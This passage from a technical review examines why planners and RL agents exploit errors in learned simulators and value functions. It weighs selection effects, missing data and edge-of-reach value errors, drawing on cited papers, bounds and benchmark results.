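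Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found a similar divergence in a learned model on 50 trajectories through a simulated maze. Gradient planning lowered the predicted distance to the goal, but the distance measured after executing the plans in the environment did not fall, so the gap widened as optimization continued. They suggest that small uphill steps may carry the plan smoothly into states that the training data never covered, as with the throwing robot. Another possible reason they give is that training on next-state prediction does nothing to make the model's slopes smooth, so the slopes may be unreliable and the ascent may settle at a false optimum.

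### Plans as adversarial examples

Researchers often compare these plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Henaff and colleagues drew the comparison after working on mazes in which an agent moves north, south, east or west. Their model received each action as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen direction and 0 for the others. Gradient ascent needs values in between, so the planner allowed mixtures, such as 40% north and 60% east, and rounded each one to the nearest valid action at the end. The optimized actions were unlike any in the training data, which contained no mixtures, and the model greatly overestimated their reward.

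Adding random noise to the actions during training raised the planner's success rate from 25.6% to 94.0% on 8 × 8 mazes and from 7.8% to 66.4% on 16 × 16 mazes. Henaff and colleagues explain this by the shape of the predictions between valid actions, which they illustrate with a one-step problem where the valid actions are −1 and +1. Networks trained with and without noise made similar predictions at both actions. Between them, the network trained without noise had false peaks and dips, while the other network's predictions improved steadily towards the better action, so the noise widened the basins of the valid actions. The success rates don't show how many of the failures without noise came from overestimated rewards, because rounding a mixture of actions to a valid one also changes the plan after the model has scored it.

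In Tian and colleagues' analogy, the actions correspond to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. To illustrate it, they optimized a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The mosaic is a better match for a faulty plan than the well-known attacks that make tiny changes to a real photograph, because a planner isn't constrained to stay close to a plan that works.

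Some planners optimize the intermediate states as well as the actions, which gives the ascent more inputs to distort. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) warns that learned models can have "brittle local geometry", so a small change to a state might move the prediction much closer to the goal. Its planner keeps gradients through the actions but blocks those through the model's state inputs, so the ascent does not search for such changes.

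### How near a tiny error set can be

The analogy would matter less if rare errors were usually far from ordinary inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled "Adversarial Spheres", proved that on one artificial task they cannot be. The task is to decide whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one around it, of radius 1.3, in n dimensions. Points are uniformly distributed on each sphere. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

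Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bound holds for any classifier, wherever its errors lie.

The proof relies on the fact that, of all error sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap around a pole is furthest from typical points. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. A cap therefore has to reach almost to the equator to cover even a tiny share of the surface, which puts it close to almost every point on the sphere. In 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of about 0.14 for errors that cover 0.1% of the sphere and 0.21 for errors that cover a millionth of it, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. On a circle, by contrast, an arc covering 0.1% is 1.27 from a random point on average.

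Gilmer and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors in a test on 20 million more. They then searched from random points, following the gradient along the sphere to increase the network's error, and found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The region from which gradient ascent led to errors was evidently far larger than the errors themselves. However, the search used the correct answer at every point to climb the error directly, whereas a planner climbs the predicted return without access to the true return. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same kind of search found no errors.

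A similar bound holds for plans if the planner draws its first action sequences from a standard Gaussian, as CEM planners often do. If a bug region contains 0.1% of that distribution, the average distance from a random plan to the region is at most about 3.1 standard deviations, regardless of the number of dimensions. A distance of 3.1 standard deviations spread evenly over 500 dimensions is a change of about 0.14 standard deviations in each.

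The theorem doesn't extend to every kind of data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that covered 1% of the images and was still 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average, so no bound that ignores the classifier could explain why its errors were so close. MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, and the states a robot visits in practice may well do the same.

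The slopes near a bug don't always lead to it, either. Suppose the jumping robot makes 50 hops with random knee angles. In half of all such sequences, at least one angle is within about 1.2 degrees of the faulty band, so a tiny change to that hop would trigger the bug. But if the angle is just below the band, the predicted return rises towards 105 degrees, and gradient ascent moves the angle further from the band.

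### Two hundred searches instead of one

A robot under model-predictive control may run hundreds of searches during one task. If each search has a 1% chance of returning a plan from the bug region and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of T searches does so is

1 − 0.99^T

which is 87% for T = 200. On average, two of the 200 plans are faulty. If the robot executes five actions before each new search, it needs only 40 searches and the chance falls to 33%. But each faulty plan then controls five steps, so the average is still two faulty steps in 200.

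Successive searches are rarely independent. The simulator stays the same and the robot's state changes only slightly, so a bug that attracted one search will probably attract the next. Many planners also begin each search from the previous solution (warm starting). *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure for CEM. After the robot executes an action, the planner shifts the mean of its last sampling distribution forward by one step, resets the spread to its initial value and samples around the shifted mean.

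The paper's planner carries over 30% of the best plans to the next search, adding a random action to the end of each. It doesn't carry over all of them because the old plans would probably outrank the new samples and, being similar to each other, reduce the spread in the first round. A plan that exploits a bug and outscores every plan that doesn't can therefore return as one of the best plans in the next search. The planner executes the first action of the best plan it has seen, so one lucky hit on a bug can determine several actions in a row.

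Warm starting can also keep a planner out of the bug. If a faulty plan always leads to another faulty plan and a sound plan to another sound one, the first search determines whether the rest are faulty. All 200 plans are then sound in 99% of tasks and faulty in 1%. The average is still two faulty plans per task, but the chance of at least one is 1%, compared with 87% if the searches were independent. Gradient ascent behaves much like this if the predicted landscape barely changes, since each search starts at the peak where the last one ended.

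CEM is probably less protected, because resetting the spread makes it explore again in every search. Suppose a search that starts from a sound plan still has a 1% chance of finding the bug, and one that starts from a faulty plan has a 90% chance of staying in the bug. The chance of at least one faulty plan in 200 remains 87%, but the average number of faulty plans rises from two to about 17.

Warm starting also adds search effort. Suppose the throwing robot has to wind up for three steps and throw on the fourth. The planner searches for the throw's motor setting four times before the robot throws, taking only two gradient steps each time. If every search starts afresh from setting 4, it ends at 6, which is the best real throw. With warm starting, the four searches end at 6, 8, 10 and 12. The robot throws at 12, where the model predicts 64 metres but the ball goes nowhere. Limiting the steps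 in each search therefore doesn't limit the total across searches. Observations made before the throw don't correct the error either, because the wind-up goes exactly as predicted.

### What execution can correct

Executing a faulty plan on the real system reveals its result. If the jumping robot bends its knee into the faulty band, the sensors measure a short hop instead of the predicted launch. The next search starts from the robot's actual state, so a single faulty plan may cause only one bad hop. Tian and colleagues point out that replanning lets an agent recover from a bad plan. But replanning can't undo a fall or a broken part, and since the simulator is unchanged, the planner may keep choosing the same angle on later hops.

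If the engineers score the plan in the simulator that produced it, observing the robot's state does not correct the error. The simulated robot does fly three metres, so the next search begins with it in mid-air, and the launch counts towards the final score. The predicted and measured returns match, so comparing them does not reveal the bug. Each further search is another chance to find a false gain.

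Pinneri and colleagues used the physics engine MuJoCo both to plan and to score in their main experiments, so that model errors would not affect their comparison of search methods. In a task where a two-legged simulated animal has to run fast, strong optimizers commonly made it roll instead, so the researchers added a heavy penalty for large body angles. The rolling may have been valid physics, in which case the flaw was in the score. Either way, replanning could not have discouraged it, because each observation came from the same engine that had predicted the speed.

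Many experiments on learned simulators combine the two cases. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, planned with a neural network and executed the plans in a conventional simulator. Replanning can then correct for the network's mistakes, but any performance gained from a bug in the conventional simulator still counts as real.

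## The case that missing data is the cause

The throwing robot's planner went wrong only after it moved well beyond the motor settings in its data. On the missing-data view, exploitation usually happens this way because a learned simulator is accurate where it has data and unreliable elsewhere. A search therefore does harm only when it leaves the range the data covers.

The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* takes this view of agents that learn from a fixed record of transitions without trying new actions. To do better than the behaviour in the record, such an agent has to act differently, so it must answer counterfactual ("what if") queries. Standard machine learning aims only for accuracy on inputs from the training distribution. The review calls the mismatch between that distribution and the one the new policy meets *distributional shift*, and attributes it both to the policy visiting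 new states and to the maximization of predicted return. It describes model exploitation as "intentionally producing out-of-distribution states and actions" for which the model wrongly predicts high returns. Optimization therefore plays a part in this view too, and the dispute with the selection view is over whether the errors have to lie outside the data.

Distributional shift can do harm without any search for high scores. The review's example is a policy that learns to imitate correct actions at recorded states and errs with a small probability e at similar states. One mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the end, so the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²e. If it could also learn the correct actions at the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only as He. With 50 steps and an e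 of 0.1%, H²e is 2.5 mistakes and He is 0.05.

### How far a search moves from its data

If the reference distribution is the training data, training usually keeps the base rate ε small. Two bounds limit how large the contamination fraction c can get as the search moves away from that data.

One uses the density ratio. If no candidate becomes more than C times likelier under the search than under the data, then no part of the bug region does either, and adding up the parts gives

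c ≤ Cε

If C is 10 and ε is 0.001, c is at most 1%. For c to reach 50%, some candidates must become at least 500 times as likely. Best-of-n selection makes a candidate at most n times as likely, and keeping the top fraction ρ makes it at most 1/ρ times as likely. The growth rates in the selection argument therefore obey the same bound.

The other bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log density ratio under the search's distribution. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the search doubles the density of half the candidates and drops the rest, every candidate it draws has a ratio of 2, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A few candidates can have very large ratios even when the divergence is small, because the divergence is an average.

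For a given c, the divergence is lowest when the search multiplies the density of the whole bug region by c/ε and that of everything else by (1 − c)/(1 − ε). Any unevenness within either part raises the average. So if the search stays within a divergence K of the data,

c·ln(c/ε) + (1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

With ε at 0.001 and c at 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × ln 500, or 3.11, and the second is −0.35. A bug region covering 0.1% of the data can therefore supply half the candidates only if K is at least 2.76 nats. Solving the inequality for other limits gives the largest possible contamination:

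| Limit K (nats) | Largest c if ε is one in a thousand | Largest c if ε is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 2.76 | 50% | 24% |

Making the bug 1,000 times rarer lowers the density-ratio bound by a factor of 1,000, but it lowers the KL bound by only a little more than half when the limit is 1 nat.

These are worst cases, and a search that can only shift the mean of a Gaussian has to move further. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and the bug region, which holds 0.1% of the data, is everything beyond a flat boundary 3.09 standard deviations from the mean. To reach a c of 50%, the search has to move its mean to the boundary, at a divergence of 3.09²/2, or 4.8 nats. In a plan with 50 dimensions, that shift can be spread evenly, at 0.44 standard deviations in each. Every action then looks ordinary although half the plans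 are faulty, much like the failing plans that Tian and colleagues found within the range of the training data.

Both bounds apply whether or not the region is a bug. If excellent plans also make up 0.1% of the data, a density-ratio limit of 10 also limits them to 1% of the search's candidates. The review adds that if the recorded agent acted uniformly at random, a tight KL limit would force the new policy to act almost at random, even though the data contain every action. With four actions, always choosing the best one gives a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at every step.

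The review suggests that a *support constraint* may work better. It forbids actions that the data rarely contain and lets the policy concentrate on any others. In a small example, an agent has to reach a goal along a line of cells, but the recorded policy strongly prefers to go left, which rarely gets it there. A constraint that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the recorded ones rules out the best policy, while a support constraint allows it. But a support constraint doesn't protect against a bug region that the data cover, because the search can still concentrate entirely on that region.

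### The simulation lemma

A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how far a simulator's errors can distort a policy's return. Kearns and Singh introduced it to study exploration, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found its exact form. Suppose each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The largest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ), a quantity also known as the effective horizon. For each state and action, compare the simulator's probabilities for the next state with the real ones. The share of probability that would have to move to make them match is the total variation distance, and δ is its largest value over all states and actions. If the simulator has the rewards right, the original lemma says that for any policy

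|predicted return − true return| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

The horizon is squared because each step can send a further δ of the probability to the wrong states, and each such error can affect all later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.1%, the limit is 9.9 out of a maximum return of 100. With δ at 2%, the limit is 198, which is larger than any possible difference.

As Lobel and Parr explain, the usual proof allows another δ of the probability to go wrong at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the predicted and true distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t, which leads to the limit

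1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

This limit is 9.0 for a δ of 0.1% and 66 for a δ of 2%. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays standing. The simulator predicts that it never falls, but the real robot has a 2% chance per step of falling and never getting up. The predicted return is 100 and the true return is 34, so the gap is 66, exactly the limit.

If a planner chooses the policy with the highest predicted return, that policy can fall short of the best one by at most twice the limit, because the prediction may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. This factor of two is much smaller than the factors of hundreds in the selection argument, but it is enough here because δ is already the largest error for any state and action. If the simulator is completely wrong about a single state and action, δ is 1 and the limit rises to 99 out of 100, however rare that state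 is.

The lemma supports a narrower form of the missing-data view. Its proof uses the error limit only at the states and actions the policy reaches, so a policy that stays where the simulator is accurate has an accurate predicted return. MOPO and MOReL, two methods that penalize uncertain predictions, rely on this idea.

Rarity does count in a bound that the review takes from Janner and colleagues, which uses the model's average error on the data, m, instead of its worst error. Let p be the total variation distance between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the recorded policy. With rewards of at most 1, the predicted return exceeds the true return by no more than

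2γ(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)² + 4p/(1 − γ)

A bug region covering 0.1% of the data adds at most 0.001 to m. If this region is the model's only fault and γ is 0.9, the model overestimates the recorded policy's return by at most 0.18. The limit rises to 4.2 for a policy that differs from the recorded one by 1%. At 3%, it exceeds 10, the largest possible return, so the guarantee is useful only for policies that behave almost exactly like the recorded one.

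### Longer horizons and overfitting

One reason to avoid long plans is that errors build up along a rollout. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) identified another in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*: a planner with a longer horizon chooses from a larger set of policies.

Suppose the planner knows the rewards but not the transitions. If the discount factor γ is zero, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so barring ties the same policy is best whatever the transitions are. As γ rises, the set of policies that could be best under some transitions gains members and loses none. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The larger the set, the more likely it is that a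 policy comes out best because of errors in the model. This is the same problem as overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits the noise in a small sample.

Jiang and colleagues' bound on the loss has two terms. The first is the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires, which falls as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which grows with the horizon and with the number of policies that could be best, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times each state-action pair appears in the data. An intermediate horizon should therefore work best, and the best horizon should lengthen with more data.

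Their experiments supported this. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random behaviour. The tasks had a γ of 0.99, but the best γ for planning was far lower on average and rose with the amount of data.

Arumugam and colleagues extended the argument to any restriction on the planner's choice of policies. The loss is at most the cost of the restriction plus twice the largest gap between model and reality for any policy still allowed. Allowing more policies can only lower the first part and raise the second. They tested three restrictions, or regularizers:

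- They lowered γ during planning and reproduced the earlier result.
- They made the planner assume that the agent would take a random action some fixed share of the time. An intermediate share worked best, and the best share fell as the data grew.
- They limited the size of the policy network. For this test, they trained a model on 40,000 episodes of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and then optimized policies inside the model. Policies with more hidden units kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they scored worse in the original environment.

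Arumugam and colleagues also calculated Jiang and colleagues' bound for the random decision problems. The bound favoured an intermediate horizon only for sample sizes between roughly 50,000 and 900,000, but in the experiments the effect appeared with a few dozen trajectories. The bound has the right shape but is too loose for choosing a horizon. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation, which plans on part of the data and scores the resulting policy on a model fitted to the rest. It came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around it.

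### When a simulator reverses a ranking

A planner can choose well with inaccurate returns as long as the simulator ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines model exploitation in terms of rankings. Let T be the real transitions, T′ the simulator's, and J a policy's expected return. The pair T and T′ is *exploitable* if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

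J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the simulator.

The main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an *open set*, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive chance, along with all the policies one can reach by changing its probabilities slightly. On such a set, the simulator either ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair, unless the simulator or reality gives every policy the same return. Outside this exception, a simulator that gives equal scores to policies that differ in reality must also reverse some pair. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the simulator uses the real reward function.

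The proof compares how the returns under T and T′ change as the policy's probabilities change. If the uphill directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. The paper shows that if the uphill directions agree throughout the open set, the two rankings agree everywhere.

The theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that are almost deterministic. So reversed pairs exist among good policies too, though the differences may be negligible. Smaller policy sets can avoid such reversals. In one of the paper's examples, the policies differ in a single probability, and the simulator blends the true transitions with 30% uniform noise. It still ranks the policies correctly, even though its returns are wrong. The theorem doesn't cover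 planners that score a finite list of candidates, such as random shooting, and the paper leaves open which finite sets are safe.

Because tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a relaxed version that counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than a margin, here written m, both in reality and in the simulator. For that to happen, the simulator must misjudge the return of at least one of the two by more than m. Lobel and Parr's limit rules this out when the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than the *safe horizon*

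H = ½ [(1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ)]

Suppose m is 1, the largest reward possible in a single step. If δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and if δ is 0.01%, it is 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate allows planning about nine times further ahead. But δ is again the worst error over all states and actions, so if the simulator is completely wrong anywhere, the safe horizon is 2 steps, whether the bug region covers a tenth of the states or a millionth.

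No horizon longer than this is safe for every simulator with a given δ, but particular simulators can do much better. In the paper's two worked examples of exploitable pairs, with γ at 0.9, the largest reversals had margins of 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

These results support the missing-data view of how large the problem is, since data that reduce the worst error also lengthen the safe horizon. They don't support the claim that errors matter only outside the data, because the main theorem applies to any simulator whose ranking is imperfect, even if the data cover every state and action.

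### Errors inside the data

A simulator can be badly wrong even about candidates that are in its data. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 grasps, each of which succeeds half the time. The engineers try each grasp five times, and their model predicts the recorded success rate. About 31 of the grasps, or 3%, succeed on all five trials by chance. The model rates these as certain to work, so the planner always picks one of them, even though every grasp has the same amount of data. Even with ten trials per grasp, there is a 62% chance that at least one grasp succeeds every time.

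Jiang and colleagues found this kind of overfitting in experiments. They estimated models from 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples of every state–action pair, so the data had no gaps. As they lengthened the planning horizon, the return in the model kept rising, while the real return rose and then fell. They also tested UCT, a planner that samples possible futures from the current state, on a benchmark problem with an exact simulator. Whether UCT sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures, it earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth grew with the number of samples. The simulator had no faults to exploit, so the errors came from UCT's limited sampling.

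A defender of the missing-data view could fairly reply that a few samples per action are still too little data, since more samples would reduce these errors. The experiments show that selection can do harm without gaps in the data, but they don't show that it concentrates on rare, large errors, because the errors were spread over all states and actions.

Other errors persist however much data of the same kind engineers collect. A network trained to minimize its average error can remain inaccurate in a small region. If its squared error is 1 on 0.1% of the recorded transitions and 0.01 on the rest, the inaccurate region raises the average by only about 10%. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave that figure unchanged, so it would do little to correct the region. The networks in Lutter and colleagues' ball-and-cup task may have had this problem at the cup's edges. Mislabelled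 training data can be a worse problem, because a network that fits the data well learns the error.

The Lunar Lander result fits either view. Larger policy networks may have steered the spacecraft into states that the 40,000 episodes never covered, or they may have fitted errors in familiar states. The scores alone don't show which happened. Finding out would require checking how well the data covered the states where the model overrated the policies.

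## The case that other faults are mistaken for exploitation

The selection and missing-data views give different reasons why simulator errors do so much harm, but both place the fault in the simulator. Some researchers doubt that simulator errors cause many of the failures attributed to them. An agent that learns from simulated experience usually has other learned parts, and a fault in one of them can also produce estimated rewards that are far too high and a policy that fails when executed. One way to test whether the simulator is at fault is to give the agent a perfect one. If the agent was failing because it exploited simulator errors, it should now succeed.

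### Failure with a perfect simulator

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on agents that learn from a fixed record of transitions. The usual method, taken from MBPO (Janner and colleagues, 2019), is to fit a model to the record, run short rollouts in it from recorded states, and train a policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions. This method fails badly on a fixed record, and researchers had blamed model errors. Methods such as MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain.

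Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties fell to zero and all these methods became the same algorithm. The table gives that algorithm's scores for three simulated robots from D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded data. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

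| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Same recipe, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

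The average fell from 96.7 to 38.5, although two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed.

The swap removed the penalties as well as the errors, so the two columns differ in two ways. But Sims and colleagues also ran the recipe with a learned model and no penalty, and it failed too. So without a penalty, the agents do badly with a learned model and, on most tasks, with a perfect one. Model errors can't be necessary for the failure, and the penalties must have been helping for some reason other than countering those errors.

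### States that rollouts reach too late

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the *value function*, a second network, written Q(s, a), that estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The agent needs it because the rollouts are so short. An episode on these tasks can last 1,000 steps, but the rollouts in their own experiments lasted one or five, a common precaution against errors that build up. The value function has to supply the rewards that would come after a rollout stops. For each transition from s to s′ with reward r, training makes the update

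Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take next. The update changes the value at s, using the value at s′ as part of its target. This works if other updates correct the value at s′.

Suppose a robot walks along a row of numbered tiles, moving at most one tile per step, and the simulator reproduces every move exactly. The record covers tiles 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts five steps. A rollout that starts on tile 10 can reach tile 14 in four steps and tile 15 on its last. That last step updates the value of tile 14 using the value of tile 15. No rollout takes a step from tile 15, so no update corrects its value, which remains whatever the network happens to output.

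Tile 15 is an *edge-of-reach state*, meaning some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it sooner. An agent trained on full-length episodes would continue past tile 15 and learn its value.

Sims and colleagues show that an error of size e in the value at the end of a k-step rollout adds γ^(k − t)e to the value error at step t. With γ at 0.99 and five-step rollouts, 96% of the error reaches the first step. The policy then picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it favours overestimates, just as a planner favours optimistic errors.

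The values can also grow without limit. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1, so that a tile's correct value is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the network gives tile 15 the same value as tile 14, the update for tile 14 is 1 + 0.99 × 100, so its value stays at 100. If the network always gives tile 15 a value 5% higher than tile 14's, each update multiplies the value of tile 14 by 0.99 × 1.05 and adds 1. After about 470 updates, the value passes ten billion.

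### Checking the rewards

Values passed ten billion in Sims and colleagues' experiments with learned models. When γ is 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size, so an agent could reach such values by exploiting the model's rewards only if those rewards were around 10^8 per step. They stayed below 10. The average was 4.89 on a HalfCheetah dataset (5.01 under the true dynamics), 2.37 on a Hopper dataset (2.44) and 3.96 on a Walker2d dataset (3.96). Inflated rewards therefore did not cause the explosion. The check is weaker evidence against milder exploitation, since a policy that gained a few per cent from model errors would be hard to detect in these averages.

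To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues built a task in which an agent moves around a plane. Its next position is its current position plus its action, and the simulator computes this exactly. The agent starts somewhere in a central square and trains on rollouts of 10 steps, although a full episode has 30. The values exploded again and the agent failed. The researchers then supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This corrected only 0.4% of states during training, and the agent learned the task. The result is stronger evidence of cause than the D4RL scores because the intervention changed only the suspected fault.

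Their practical remedy, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each target. The estimates differ most for states that no update has corrected, so those states get low values. RAVL averaged 93.8 on the nine D4RL datasets with learned dynamics and 96.0 with true dynamics. With protection against edge-of-reach states in place, removing every model error raised the average by only about two points, and even that difference is uncertain because the researchers retuned one setting for the true dynamics.

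### Values for states that do not exist

The reward check does not rule out every way a simulator can mislead an agent, because a model can predict every reward correctly and still send the agent to a state that does not exist. No real experience can correct the value of such a state. In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) studied these "hallucinated" states in Dyna, a design in which an agent learns from each real step and then makes extra updates from simulated steps. They hypothesize that an agent learns worse policies when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

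They tested it in Borderworld, a grid with a goal at the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. The model was exact except for one planted error: it predicted that an agent beside the border could step into it. They also set the initial values high, so the border cells looked attractive.

For example, suppose the initial values are 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and a cell beside the border is ten steps from the goal. The cell's correct value is 0.9^9, or 0.39. A simulated step into the border gives a target of 0.9, so the agent learns to prefer the border. When it tries the move in reality, it stays where it is, and the update lowers the value of that move. But the agent can never enter the border cell to correct the value there, so the next simulated step raises the value of the move again.

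Jafferjee and colleagues compared several ways of using the model. Three updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states, and in each the agent improved briefly and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, cells near the border still had high values, and the agent headed for the border when it came close. Two other versions ran the model backwards, predicting which states could have led to a real one, and updated values only towards those of real states. Both learned faster than an agent that used no model, despite the same kind of model error.

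The researchers then repeated the comparison on three standard tasks with learned models, no planted errors and random initial values. The three versions that had failed in Borderworld again did worse than learning without a model. But in an extended version of the paper, two of those three beat learning without a model on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

Hallucinated values are a mixed case, because the failure requires both a simulator error and an uncorrected value. If the border cells had started at zero, the same simulator error would not have attracted the agent. By contrast, in Sims and colleagues' experiments with true dynamics, the states were real and the simulator was correct.

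### Training for the wrong objective

A model can also lead to poor plans because it is trained for average accuracy over the recorded data, while planning requires predictions that rank plans correctly for one task. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert et al., 2020) named this problem *objective mismatch*.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares how well learned models predict data, measured by likelihood, with the reward a CEM planner earns using them. It covers 1,000 models for Cartpole and 2,400 for HalfCheetah. Models with higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole state space. A model can raise its likelihood on that broader data by improving its predictions for states the task never visits.

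Another experiment deliberately made a Cartpole model worse for planning. The model initially earned a reward of 176. An evolutionary search then adjusted the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except for a spike at one time step.

Neither result shows that the planner exploited a model error. The reward would also fall if the model made a pessimistic error and wrongly predicted that the best plan would fail. Identifying exploitation would require comparing the chosen plan's predicted return with its true return and tracing the excess to a model error. The second experiment also searched for harmful models rather than harmful plans. It showed that a model with good likelihood can lead to bad plans, but not how often ordinary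 training produces such a model.

Even a gap between predicted and true returns can have a cause other than exploitation. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that counts rewards only over the next H steps. A greedy action brings a steady income during those steps and a large penalty M after them, for a total of H + 1 − M. If H is 10 and M is 100, the total is −89, yet the learner still ranks the greedy policy best. This can happen without any error in the dynamics or the estimated rewards, because the penalty falls outside the H steps that the learner counts.

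### The same concentration in another component

A defender of the selection view can accept all of Sims and colleagues' findings and still claim their toy task as support, because a search for high scores again concentrated on rare errors, although the errors were in the value function. The agent's performance rose for the first 25 epochs (rounds of training). It then began to aim for states and actions it had never tried, whose estimated values could be too high. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, where it got no corrective feedback. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

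The 0.4% roughly indicates how rarely an agent reaches these states when no false values attract it. An edge-of-reach state can only be the last of the ten states that a rollout visits after its start, so such states make up at most 10% of those visited. If the 0.4% is a share of the same states, the amplification factor cannot exceed 25, even if every rollout ends in an edge-of-reach state.

This reply is correct but incomplete. The effect of selection depends on how candidates rank, whichever component produced the ranking. But an engineer who wants to fix the agent needs to know which component is at fault, because a better simulator would not have helped this agent. The errors also differ from a fixed bug like the knee-angle fault, which always adds the same height to a jump, because an error at the edge of reach can grow with every update.

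Experiments by Sims and colleagues show that an uncertainty penalty may rescue an agent by keeping it away from states with untrained values. This refutes the common inference that an agent rescued by such a penalty must have been exploiting its model. States with untrained values tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also uncertain. The evidence for this overlap is moderate. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the disagreement among RAVL's value functions.

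Their findings don't apply to a planner that only adds up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps, because it has no value function that could be wrong. They also don't explain away direct evidence of a simulator fault, such as the ball that passed through the cup in Lutter and colleagues' learned model.

### How far the result extends

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that edge-of-reach effects dominate in the main offline benchmarks because the models for those benchmarks are highly accurate. They expect model error and edge-of-reach effects to occur together elsewhere. Their tests on tasks with camera images are consistent with this, since RAVL did better when they kept a penalty for model uncertainty.

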